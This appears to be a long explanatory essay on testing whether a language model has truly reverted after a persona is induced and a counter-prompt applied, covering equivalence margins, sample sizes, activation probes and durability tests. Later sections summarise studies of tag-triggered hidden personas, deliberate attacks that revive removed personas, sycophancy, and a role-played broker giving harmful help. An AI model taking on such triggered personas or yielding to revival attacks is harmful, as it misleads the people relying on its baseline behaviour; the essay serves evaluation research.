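With zero tolerance, the test detected even the least altered fine-tuned model almost 80 percent of the time, using at most 2,000 samples, and raised false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. In the captain's case, the test would compare the same model in the baseline and recovered contexts.

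If the stake never reaches 20, the arms may be close, or the tester may have stopped too early. For the same reason, a failure to reject in Zhou and colleagues' test, which has the same kind of null hypothesis, doesn't establish that the difference is "within tolerance", although they suggest reading it that way.

### A short list of features

The practical alternative is to run TOST on a few named features, such as nautical language, persona claims and refusals. If each feature appears in about 10 percent of replies and the margin is 5 points, a fully recovered model has an 80 percent chance of passing on any one feature with about 620 replies per arm, each to a different prompt. Its chance of passing on all three is lower. The same replies can be used to test every feature, and the required sample size doesn't depend on how many different replies the model could give.

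Testing even one feature can take more data than people expect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that storing a model's weights at lower precision causes "negligible degradation". Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions. Showing that they are within 2 points would take 2,730 questions, even if their true accuracy is the same. None of 17 published claims of this kind could be checked against a standard that its author had set.

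TOST on three features also proves much less than a bound on total variation, which would limit the change in every behaviour, including unmeasured ones. A model could pass all three tests and still have become curt, or have started steering every conversation towards the weather. An upper bound on an embedding-based MMD can catch some of these changes, and it needs no new replies if the tester already has several per prompt.

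I still expect most testers to base their main claim on the features, because they can explain what the margin means. A company can decide whether five more nautical emails in every hundred are acceptable, but hardly anyone can say whether an MMD² of 0.010 is.

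## How large a remaining difference counts as incomplete reversion?

A remaining difference counts as incomplete reversion when it is larger than the equivalence margin. The tester has to choose that margin because it can't be calculated from the replies. For example, an equivalence test can show that the rate of nautical language remains less than 5 percentage points above baseline. Whether a 5-point difference would matter depends on who reads the replies and what they use them for.

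The best-known agreed margin comes from drug regulation. Before a company sells a generic drug, regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration generally want a comparison of how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream from the generic and from the original. The 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages has to lie between 80 and 125 percent. Because 1.25 is 1/0.8, swapping the two products doesn't change the result. The limits reflect a medical judgement that differences of about 20 percent rarely matter to patients, and regulators set narrower limits for some drugs where small differences are dangerous.

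Nobody has agreed on such a margin for language models, and the drug limits don't transfer well. If persona claims appear in 4 percent of baseline replies, limits of 80 to 125 percent allow a range of 3.2 to 5 percent, which only a very large study could confirm. If the model mentions the sea in 60 percent of its baseline replies about boats, the same limits allow anything from 48 to 75 percent. A margin in percentage points is usually easier to interpret. The procedure used for drugs can still be followed, with people who understand the consequences agreeing on a margin in advance and the whole interval having to fit inside it.

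### Four ways to justify a margin

The margin can be based on the harm a remaining difference would do, and this is the only one of the four approaches that ties the margin to a consequence. Suppose a company's assistant answers 10,000 customer emails a week, and the company could tolerate 200 extra emails in which the assistant claims to have been to sea. The margin is then 2 percentage points. The margins above and below the baseline can also differ, for example when leftover persona claims would embarrass the company but a slight avoidance of boats would not.

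Often, though, nobody knows how much harm one more persona claim would do. The probe set may also contain far more questions about boats than the company's inbox does, so a 2-point difference on the probes may not correspond to 200 emails. Halving the margin also quadruples the number of prompts the tester needs.

**Baseline replicates.** A tester can instead base the margin on how much two baseline collections differ from each other. This needs no judgement about harm, and it seems fair not to require the recovered arm to match the baseline more closely than the baseline matches itself. Carmichael (2026) set a threshold in a similar way in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, which trained simple classifiers to predict a language model's errors from its internal activity. Carmichael counted a correlation of 0.15 or less as no signal because classifiers with random weights,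 shuffled labels or too little data scored near or below that level.

But the spread between replicates reflects how small a difference a study can detect, which may have little to do with how large a difference matters. The spread shrinks as the tester collects more data. If 4 percent of replies contain persona claims, the standard error of the difference between two baselines is 1.4 percentage points with 400 replies each and 0.7 with 1,600. The spread is also larger for erratic models. In the questionnaire experiment described earlier, DeepSeek V3.2's scores varied about seven times as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so a margin based on this spread would let DeepSeek drift about seven times as far.

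If the margin is twice the standard error, a model that has returned completely to its baseline will pass only about 28 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the margin has to be about 2.9 standard errors.

One way to set the threshold is to measure the effect of a change known to be harmless, such as a paraphrase. If users don't care whether a question begins "What should I pack" or "What do I need to pack", then a remaining difference no larger than the one this rewording causes in the model's behaviour is probably tolerable. Unlike the noise between replicates, the true effect of a paraphrase doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

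In some of Shnaidman's controls, all the messages in which the user pushed a wrong answer were removed. That answer's average probability then ranged from 1.4 points below its baseline to 2.0 points above it across the five combinations of model and question set. A margin of 2.5 points on this measure is therefore just above what a harmless change of context can produce.

A margin based on "harmless" wording changes can be too wide, because a change that looks harmless can have a large effect. Dots in a statistician's name changed one model's "Yes" figure by about 8 points, and few people would accept 8 points of remaining captain behaviour on those grounds. A tester can also get a generous margin by trying paraphrases until one has a large effect. Using the typical effect of several paraphrases written in advance is safer.

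The tester can set the threshold as a fraction of the induced shift, for example by requiring the counter-prompt to undo 90 percent of it. This makes results comparable across models and measures, even when one measure is a percentage and another is a score from 1 to 5. But the number of points allowed to remain then depends on the strength of the exposure. With a 90 percent requirement, the remaining difference can be up to 8 points after a shift of 80 points, but only half a point after a shift of 5.

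When the tester can estimate harm, it is the best starting point for setting the margin. Replicates and paraphrases are then useful as checks, since a margin smaller than the differences they produce will fail models that nobody would describe as changed. The retained fraction instead measures how well the counter-prompt worked.

### The rules applied to published results

Four of Shnaidman's results show how a 10 percent rule and a margin of 2.5 points can lead to different conclusions. The table applies both to the published averages, ignoring their uncertainty for now. The differences are in percentage points.

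| Model and questions | Induced shift | Residual difference | Retained fraction | Within 10% of the shift? | Within 2.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 82.4 | 65.9 | 0.80 | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 85.7 | 3.7 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 72.6 | −5.8 | −0.08 | Yes | No |
| Gemma-2-9B, TruthfulQA | 15.2 | 0.9 | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |

Mistral fails by any sensible rule. Qwen2.5-14B still differs from its baseline by 3.7 points, but it passes the 10 percent rule because its shift was so large that 10 percent of it is 8.6 points. If the user had argued less forcefully and moved the model by only 30 points, the same 3.7-point difference would have been 12 percent of the shift, and the model would have failed.

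The same final behaviour can pass or fail depending on how far the model was from its baseline before the reset. That makes sense when comparing counter-prompts, but someone who uses the model after the reset is affected only by the remaining 3.7 points. A claim that the model is back at its baseline should therefore be judged by the absolute margin.

### When the induced shift is small

The retained fraction is unstable when the induced shift is small, because a small error in the denominator changes the result a lot. Shnaidman omits a similar ratio from one table because it is uninformative when the gap in its denominator is small or negative.

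Fieller's method gives an interval for a ratio. For a candidate fraction f, the tester calculates

(R − B) − f × (E − B)

If f is the true retained fraction, this quantity is zero apart from noise. The 90 percent interval contains every f for which the quantity is within 1.645 standard errors of zero. In the next table, the estimated fraction is always 0.05, and the two differences have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 points.

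| Induced shift (points) | Residual difference (points) | 90% interval for the retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −0.39 to 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | Any value |

With a shift of 3 points, the data can't rule out a true shift of zero, so they can't rule out any value for the fraction that remains. The shift and the remaining difference are both measured against the same baseline arm, so their errors are correlated. Resampling whole prompts, with their replies from all three arms, accounts for this correlation, but the resampled fractions are still unreliable when the shift is close to zero.

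A tester who only wants to apply a 10 percent rule can avoid the division. For each prompt i, the tester calculates

uᵢ = (Rᵢ − Bᵢ) − 0.1 × (Eᵢ − Bᵢ)

vᵢ = (Rᵢ − Bᵢ) + 0.1 × (Eᵢ − Bᵢ)

If the exposure clearly raised the measure, the retained fraction is below 0.1 when the average of u is below zero, and above −0.1 when the average of v is above zero. The tester checks each condition with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the exposure didn't clearly shift the measure, the tester shouldn't report a fraction.

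Gemma-2-9B shows the problem in real data. Its residue on TruthfulQA has a 90 percent interval of about −1.2 to 3.0 points, much like that of Qwen2.5-7B. Divided by Gemma's shift of 15.2 points, this becomes −0.08 to 0.20, so the 10 percent rule can't be settled. Divided by Qwen's shift of 83 points, a similar interval becomes −0.01 to 0.04, an easy pass. (Both calculations treat the induced shift as exact.)

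### One set of tolerances in use

Shnaidman set out three families of tolerances for deciding whether a model has recovered. A model has to meet all five conditions in a family. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answer options.

| Measure | Requirement | Strict | Main | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the pushed answer | Within this distance of baseline, either way | 2.5 points | 5 points | 7.5 points |
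| Accuracy | No more than this below baseline | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| Probability of the correct answer | No more than this below baseline | 2.5 points | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| Entropy | No more than this above baseline | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the likeliest option | No more than this below baseline | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |

The recovery counts reported earlier, such as 2 of 14 for the ordinary reset, use the strict family. Shnaidman makes the choice of family visible by writing down all three, which few studies do. But Shnaidman published no counts for the main and loose families across all fourteen combinations, so readers can't see directly how much the choice matters.

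Four of the five conditions are one-sided, so they don't limit improvement. On MMLU-Pro, the published averages imply that the trusted evidence, which gave the models the correct answers, left the pushed answer about 2.7 points below its baseline. That meets the main tolerance but not the strict one. The other four conditions would almost certainly hold, since better and more confident answers can't violate them. The main tolerances would therefore count these averages as a restored baseline, although accuracy had risen from 37 to 90 percent.

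Even the two-sided condition may not have worked as described. The published averages support only one of the two strict recoveries after an ordinary reset, Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA. The other must be Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, even though it had overshot by 5.8 points. Every strict recovery also passes a broader rule by definition, and only Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5-14B passed that rule. Qwen's residue of 3.7 points is above the strict limit, which leaves Llama. The most likely explanation is that the software checked only whether the residue was too high.

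The criterion ignores uncertainty, which is most serious for accuracy, where the strict tolerance is 1 point. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.8 points, so a model that had recovered perfectly would often fall outside the tolerance by chance. With this much variation between questions, an equivalence test with a 1-point margin would need about 14,600 questions, but Shnaidman used 500.

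### A measure of severity

Besides the pass-or-fail criterion, Shnaidman measured how far the answers were from recovery with a method called Clean-Counterfactual Tube Projection (CCTP). For each question, it blends the model's option scores after the reset, z(R), with its scores at baseline, z(B):

z(α) = (1 − α) × z(R) + α × z(B)

It then finds α*, the smallest α that brings the answers close enough to the baseline. Answers are close enough if the top answer is the same, its probability is no more than 5 points lower, and the entropy, the highest probability and the Kullback-Leibler divergence are within set limits. If the answers are already close enough after the reset, α* is 0. A value near 1 means that they become close enough only at or very near the baseline itself.

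The average α* was 0.34 on TruthfulQA and 0.61 on MMLU-Pro, a difference of 0.27 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.29). This is consistent with the larger residues on the harder questions.

CCTP has two advantages over the five averages. It works question by question, so a wrong answer on one question can't cancel a right answer on another, and its limit on the divergence also restricts overshoot. However, α* does not measure the share of the influence that remains. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 80 percent at baseline. If the probability after the reset is 60 percent, α* is about 0.71. If it is 20 percent, the remaining difference is three times as large, but α* rises only to 0.90.

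### Returned, not returned or undetermined

A tester who has fixed a margin can read the verdict from the 90 percent interval for the residual difference:

- **Returned:** the whole interval lies between the two margins.
- **Not returned:** the whole interval lies beyond one of the margins, on either side.
- **Undetermined:** the interval extends across a margin.

Shnaidman published 95 percent intervals for the pushed answer, so these verdicts can be applied to the ordinary reset. Narrowing the intervals to 90 percent doesn't change any verdict.

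| Margin | Returned | Not returned | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 points | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 7.5 points | 3 | 10 | 1 |

Ten of the fourteen combinations fail at every margin. Of these ten, Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro is the closest to its baseline, and its interval starts at 15.7 points. The conclusion that an ordinary reset often fails therefore does not depend on the choice of margin.

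At the strict margin of 2.5 points, no combination of model and benchmark has been shown to return to baseline. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B differ from baseline on TruthfulQA by only about 1 point, but their intervals extend past 2.5 points. Llama on TruthfulQA is apparently one of the two official recoveries, but by this margin it has not returned, because its whole interval lies below −2.5 points.

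The study was too small for its strict margin. Given the variation seen in Qwen2.5-7B, a perfectly recovered model would pass a 500-question test about 13 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 1,300 questions.

*The Organization of Inference* contains a clear example of an undetermined result from another field. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested whether AI coding agents solve more software problems if they plan before they start. With a limit of 12,000 tokens per attempt, planning lowered the success rate by an estimated 10.0 points (95 percent interval −20.4 to 0.0). The difference was not significant (p = 0.099). The equivalence test, with a margin of 10 points, gave a p-value of 0.50 because the estimate was exactly at the margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a substantial penalty remained possible.

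If the result is undetermined, the tester needs more data, and nobody should describe the model as back at its baseline until that data supports it. The tester should plan any extra testing in advance, because adding fifty prompts at a time and stopping at the first pass gives an unrecovered model many chances to pass by luck.

### How the margin decides the result

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared five language model designs that differ in how they choose which few of many small subnetworks process each token. On prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 5 of the 10 pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all 10 were with a margin of 0.03. The interval for the most different pair ran from −0.030 to −0.017, so that pair passed at 0.03 only if an interval that touches the margin counts as inside it.

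They justify the 0.03 margin by comparing it with two other differences. Two training runs of the same design differed by 0.013, and a conventional design outperformed the best of the five by 0.033, which they treat as clearly outside the group. Placing a margin between a harmless difference and a real one is reasonable, but 0.03 is very close to 0.033. The interval for the conventional design's advantage runs from 0.025 to 0.041, which includes 0.03, so that comparison is undetermined under the three verdicts above. Both differences also come from the study's own runs, so they can't show that the margin was chosen before the results were known.

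*Response drift across frontier large language models* has a similar problem. In that study, 47 people rated how far ten models' answers departed from expert answers. Eight models departed by 78 to 81 percent, and the other two by less than 50 percent. The paper justifies its 5-point equivalence margin by arguing that 5 points is negligible compared with the gap between the two groups, which ranged from 30 to 48 points across subjects. All 28 pairs of models within the group of eight were equivalent at the 5-point margin, and 24 were equivalent at a 3-point margin.

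In the paper's results, the gap in one subject, specialist professional knowledge, is only 19.2 points, so the 5-point margin is about a quarter of that gap. More importantly, a large gap between two groups doesn't show that users would overlook a 5-point difference within one of them. Justifying a captain margin by the size of the induced shift has the same flaw.

The reported passes may also not come from the test the paper describes, which treats two models' scores as unrelated samples. Judging by the published intervals, that test would give a 90 percent interval of about −1 to 6.6 points for the difference between Llama and ChatGPT, which doesn't fit inside a 5-point margin. Comparing the models question by question could give a narrower interval and explain the passes, because their scores rose and fell together.

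### When every measure has to pass

A claim that the model is back at its baseline usually rests on several measures, such as persona claims, nautical language, refusals, reply length and accuracy. Each measure needs its own margin, and the simplest rule is that the model must fall within the margin on every measure.

A rule that requires a model to pass all five tests needs no correction for the number of tests, just as TOST needs none because both of its one-sided tests must pass. If one pass out of five were enough, a correction would be needed, because an unrecovered model would have five chances to pass by luck.

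Requiring a model to pass on every measure lowers the test's power. If a recovered model has a 90 percent chance of passing on each of five independent measures, it has a 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, chance of passing on all five. An 80 percent chance overall requires about 96 percent on each measure. That raises the constant in the sample-size formula from 8.6 to 13.4, so the tester needs about 56 percent more prompts. If the measures tend to pass and fail together, power falls by less.

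A pass on one measure doesn't carry over to another, so dropping measures to save prompts risks missing a difference. Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared three of their designs on three question-answering benchmarks, with a margin of 2 points. Only one of the nine comparisons passed, and the design with the best prediction loss did worst on two of the benchmarks. The models were small and scored near chance, so these results are weak evidence about the designs. A tester should therefore choose a few measures for which a failure would change the decision, and report any others without a pass or fail verdict.

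### Prompts that the average hides

A model can pass every test based on averages and still behave badly on a few prompts. If the captain appears in every reply to 8 of 400 prompts and in no replies to the rest, the average remaining difference is only 2 percentage points. That may be acceptable if the 8 prompts are about boats, but not if they are about drug doses.

On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B had an average residue of 3.7 points, yet the pushed answer became more probable on only 34 percent of the questions, so larger rises on that minority must have outweighed the rest. After the reset, the model got 39 of the questions it had answered correctly at baseline wrong, or about a tenth of them. It also got 27 right that it had previously got wrong, so the net loss was only 12 questions.

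One remedy is to give important groups of prompts, such as medical questions, their own margins. Another is to limit the share of prompts with a large residue, for example by allowing no more than 2 percent to exceed 30 points.

However, noise can make individual prompts look worse than they are. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10 percent of replies to every prompt in both arms, and the tester collects ten replies per prompt in each arm. By chance alone, about 3 percent of prompts, or 12 out of 400, will show a rise of 30 points or more. To estimate how many such changes are due to chance, the tester can count how many prompts change this much between two baseline collections. The tester can then collect perhaps a hundred new replies to each prompt that showed a large rise. Most chance rises will disappear in the new replies, while real ones will remain.

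### Fixing the margin before the data

The margin has to be in place before anyone sees the recovered arm. Baseline data can safely inform the choice, because they don't reveal how well the counter-prompt worked. A workable order is:

1. Choose the measures, and set a margin for each from the harm a difference would do.
2. Collect baseline replicates and replies to paraphrases, and check that the margins are larger than the differences between them.
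3. Calculate the number of prompts needed.
4. Save a dated record of the margins on both sides, the number of prompts, the rule for combining measures and the plan for an undetermined result.
5. Collect the exposed and recovered arms, along with a fresh baseline from the same period.

The record can also include a stricter and a looser margin, as long as it identifies the one used for the verdict. It should also specify how missing replies will be handled. Zhang and colleagues had one attempt that produced no valid result. Before looking at the differences between conditions, they decided to analyse it both as a failure and as a success. The estimated effect of planning was −10.0 points in one analysis and −9.6 in the other, so neither analysis established equivalence.

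## Can a model pass the test while the exposure still affects it?

A model can pass the test while the exposure still affects it, because the result covers only the probes, the turn and the settings that the tester sampled. Suppose the tester asked 400 everyday questions in English straight after the counter-prompt, and the model passed. The model might still talk like a sailor thirty turns later, or when a user asks about shipwrecks or calls it "Captain" again.

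Adding more questions doesn't necessarily make the test more sensitive. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of questions about Adolf Hitler's life with harmless first-person answers. They then asked it unrelated questions and had another model rate the replies from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned). On five questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the average rating fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions it fell only from about 91 to 74, because the Hitler persona hardly changed the replies to many of them.

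### Traces in the answers to nonsense questions

An effect can also remain in the probabilities without changing many answers. Suppose the model answers "Yes" to each of 400 odd questions with a probability of 50 percent at baseline and 54 percent after the counter-prompt. The difference is within a 5-point margin, and a single answer is almost no help in telling which arm it came from. But a tester who counted the yeses in all 400 answers would identify the arm correctly about 79 percent of the time. A tester who can read the probabilities would see the shift as a rise in the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), from 0 to 0.16.

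In the LessWrong post *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) used nonsense questions to find out which persona a model had just played. One system prompt told the model to give harmful advice in a single field, such as medicine, finance or sport, and a contrasting prompt asked for sound advice. After the model had answered questions in that field, Radmard asked it questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" helped identify the persona.

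Radmard then chose the most revealing questions, paired each with the answer that one of the personas had made relatively more likely, and used these questions and one-word answers as the history of a new conversation. A history from the harmful persona usually made harmful advice more probable than the same questions with random answers did. This happened in every field in Mistral Small 24B, but in Llama 3.1 8B only the history collected after medical advice had a robust effect in every field.

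In another experiment, Radmard removed the persona prompt before asking the nonsense questions but left the dangerous advice in the conversation. The effect then reversed for Mistral. Radmard suggests that the model may have become defensive after reading bad advice that nothing in the context explained, but didn't test this. A developer who deletes the captain prompt but keeps the captain's replies creates a similar situation, and might also see the effect reverse.

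The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments included no counter-prompt, so they don't show that such traces survive one. The post also gives no figure for how accurately the answers identify a persona, and it covers only two fairly small models. Radmard intentionally made the effect larger by selecting the most revealing questions, so typical questions would show a smaller one. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post as below the site's standard for writing about AI, although the NeurIPS machine learning conference lists *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* on its website.

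A tester with an open model could check for a lasting effect by asking nonsense questions in all three arms and comparing the answer probabilities. The better evidence that the captain remains would be a shift from baseline in the recovered arm that matches the direction of the exposed arm's shift, question by question. A difference between the recovered and baseline arms alone would be weak evidence, since almost any change of context may move these probabilities.

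### Normal conversation in the wrong role

Paul, the agent whose software dropped its persona after the first turn, shows how a model can seem to have recovered when it hasn't. In Fraile Navarro's main experiment, automated check-in messages arrived before a person wrote to the agent. The agent then failed visibly in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by treating Paul as somebody else. It failed in none of the 20 sessions where the software supplied the persona on every turn. When the user objected, 13 of the 37 agents went back to chatting normally. In the follow-up described earlier, only one of 18 such agents still answered as Paul when asked who was speaking.

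Other agents never failed visibly. When Fraile Navarro left the name "Paul" out of the user's message in ten sessions, all ten agents replied without any sign of confusion, but they all identified themselves as Claude when asked directly. The change of identity therefore did not depend on the name, which had only made it visible.

Paul's case is the reverse of the captain's. His persona was supposed to stay, but the agent slipped back to the model's default identity, which is the result a counter-prompt is meant to produce. We therefore can't use the failure rates to predict how often a captain persona persists after a counter-prompt. Still, in both cases, a normal tone doesn't show which role a model is in, and a single word in the probe can determine whether a difference is visible.

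Another experiment is closer to the captain's case. A person talked with Paul at length before the persona disappeared from the system prompt, and none of the 20 agents showed visible confusion afterwards. Fraile Navarro concludes that a conversation can sustain a persona for a while, which suggests that deleting the captain prompt may not be enough to end the role. But the ten agents that called themselves Claude had shown no visible confusion either, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. All the experiments also used the same model and the same type of agent software.

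Nothing in the conversation showed that the persona was gone. Fraile Navarro confirmed that it was by logging the requests to the model, in which the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. A tester who works through an app should log the requests if possible, because the app may add or drop text that affects the result.

### Later turns

A test run straight after the counter-prompt measures the counter-prompt's effect while it is still the most recent instruction. Shnaidman's results, for example, come from the model's first answer after the reset, so even the good recoveries might not have lasted.

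An instruction to avoid something may become less effective as the conversation continues. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models not to mention a concept, then added other text. The instruction made the concept more accessible to the model, an effect they call rebound. Rebound grew when the added text was longer or had meaningful content, while repetition helped suppress it. They studied single concepts, so the result may not apply to a whole persona, but a counter-prompt such as "don't talk like a sailor" is also an instruction to avoid something.

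The effect could also shrink, since personas faded over long dialogues in the experiments described earlier. Only testing the model again later would show whether the effect has changed.

### Cues that bring the persona back

A persona can disappear from ordinary replies and return when the user gives a particular cue. Berczi and colleagues created a Hitler persona of this kind without changing the model's weights. They mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of examples in which the model answered as an AI, and put tags around only the Hitler facts. When a new question had the tags, the model nearly always identified as Hitler, but without them it stayed closer to the normal assistant. Tagging the AI examples instead reversed the pattern, so the tags caused the difference.

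A tester who asked only untagged questions could easily have missed the persona. For the captain, the cue might be the ship's name, a greeting such as "Ahoy" or the layout of the original messages.

A counter-prompt might also fail to affect a persona if it doesn't include the cue. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when the tags were present, then added examples of it answering as an AI. The share of persona replies fell from 60 percent to zero when these examples included the tags, but rose to 72 percent when they didn't. The rise could be chance (p is about 0.07 if each figure comes from 100 replies, the number they used elsewhere), but the share showed no sign of falling. Because this persona was in the weights, the result is only indirect evidence about one that exists in the conversation.

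Deliberate attempts to bring back a persona can succeed where ordinary questions fail. Li and colleagues edited models' weights to remove personas, then had another model write five successive prompts per question to bring the persona out, and counted the strongest result. For an edited Llama-3.1-8B, the average rating of sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) rose from 0.02 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. The same model had passed an easier durability test, with sycophancy staying at or below 0.22 through five turns of scripted conversation.

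### What a model's activations add

Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its network as it processes text. A tester with an open model can compare them between arms, which may reveal an effect that the probes missed. Lu and colleagues devised a measure for this purpose, the Assistant Axis:

1. Collect replies to the same questions from the model in its default voice and in many roles.
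2. Keep the role replies that play the role fully.
3. Average the activations at one layer of the network over all the tokens in the replies. This gives one list of numbers, or vector, for each role and one for the default voice.
4. Subtract the average of the role vectors from the default vector. The result, a, is the Assistant Axis.

If a new reply has average activations h, its position on the axis is its projection:

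(h · a) / ‖a‖

A high projection means the activations resemble those of the default assistant. To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. In all three models they tested, the projection fell during therapy-like and philosophical conversations, which is the drift described earlier.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the projection. A reading taken after a question about tax may therefore reflect the question more than any remaining effect of the captain. The tester should compare readings for the same probe in each arm, just as they compare replies.

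A model's activations can return to baseline without its behaviour doing so. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection of the model's activations was back in the assistant's range. But when the user asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in only half of the runs. Across the study's set of harmful questions, models that weren't given such a role gave harmful replies at most 4.5 percent of the time.

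The axis can miss a persona because it reduces thousands of numbers to one. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant along the axis, but the demon role leads to more harmful replies. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale and does not claim that it is the one true direction of the assistant persona.

Ding and colleagues tested the connection directly by adding a vector to the activations of Qwen 3 32B after a long coding session, which moved the projection back towards the assistant. The model's score for replying like an assistant fell by 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 3, instead of recovering. However, they changed only one layer, and restoring the projection to its old value doesn't reverse everything that had changed it.

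The model's activations also don't need to return to baseline for it to pass the test. A model can answer "56" to "What is 7 times 8?" with or without a captain in its context, even though it has processed different text in each case. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines models told to suppress a concept. The concept was much easier to recover from their activations than when the text had never contained it, though harder than after an ordinary mention. A model could therefore avoid all sailor talk while the concept of the sea was still clearly detectable in its activations.

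Activations can still track behaviour closely. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona and found a correlation of 0.92 between the persona's strength in the activations and the log-odds of answering as the persona would. If a recovered model's activations differ from those in the baseline arm, the tester has good reason to write more probes, but not enough evidence to fail the model.

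Internal readings also depend on which prompts and languages the tester samples. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with an evil persona that appears only after a trigger. Its activations moved in the evil direction only when the trigger was present, so a reading without it would have looked normal. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares the assistant direction in other languages with the English one. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, was 0.92 for widely used languages but 0.71 for languages with little training data. An assistant direction computed in English may therefore be a poor measure of a conversation in a language with little training data.

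### Does a hidden effect matter?

If no feasible probe can find a difference, the remaining effect may not matter to anyone who uses the model. For a company that uses the model to answer customer emails, traces of a captain in the activations do no harm if they never change a reply.

Requiring identical activations would also be pointless. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different internal states. If so, a model with the exposure still in its context would fail however well it behaved. A model that had only had a harmless, unrelated conversation would fail too, and either could pass only if the earlier messages were deleted.

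This argument is convincing when the probes represent the model's actual use. Suppose a company tests the model on 400 independent emails from its inbox, and the model never answers as the captain. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such answers is about 0.75 percent, or 75 of the 10,000 emails the company answers each week. The company may decide that this rate is acceptable.

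The argument is much weaker if the probes omit situations that users will create, or if somebody has a reason to revive the persona. It also depends on how thoroughly the tester looked, since finding no difference after twenty questions about packing means little.

### Tests of durability and re-elicitation

Follow-up tests check whether the recovery lasts and whether the persona is unusually easy to bring back. A normal model can play a sea captain on request, so bringing the captain back doesn't by itself show that the exposure left an effect. Each test below therefore compares the recovered model with one that never played the captain and instead had a neutral conversation of the same length, ending with the same counter-prompt.

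| Test | What the tester does after the counter-prompt | Comparison arm |
|---|---|---|
| Later turns | Asks the probes after 1, 10 and 50 further turns, using separate copies | Neutral conversation with the same number of further turns |
| Cue | Calls the model "Captain" or names its ship | Neutral conversation with the same cue |
| Gradual return | Adds more and more hints that the model is a captain | Neutral conversation with the same hints, and one with a different persona |
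| Deliberate attack | Has another model make five attempts to revive the captain | Neutral conversation with five attempts |

For later turns, the tester also needs an exposed arm of the same length, because the captain may fade without a counter-prompt.

Cues can affect any model. If the greeting "Ahoy, Captain" produces nautical language in 30 percent of replies after the neutral conversation and 33 percent after the captain conversation, the residual difference is 3 percentage points.

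The gradual test counts how many hints a model needs before it adopts a role. In Berczi and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts. Suppose a model needs six hints to become a captain after the neutral conversation but only two after the captain conversation. The earlier role still affects it, even if it passed the main test. If it needs ten after the captain conversation, the counter-prompt has made it more resistant to the role than it was at baseline.

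The arm with a different persona shows whether the effect is specific to the captain. Without it, a tester might attribute to the captain an effect that any persona would have caused. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using lists of facts to give models the personas of historical figures. In one analysis, the measured effect was 0.88 with facts about the right person and 0.33 with encyclopaedia text. With facts about other people it was 0.67, about three quarters of the effect with the right person.

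A deliberate attack needs the same number of attempts in both arms, because keeping the worst of several replies makes any model look worse. If 4 percent of baseline replies contain a persona claim, the chance that at least one of five independent replies will contain one is about 18 percent. The attacking model should also write its prompts separately for each arm, since prompts refined against the recovered model might work less well on the baseline.
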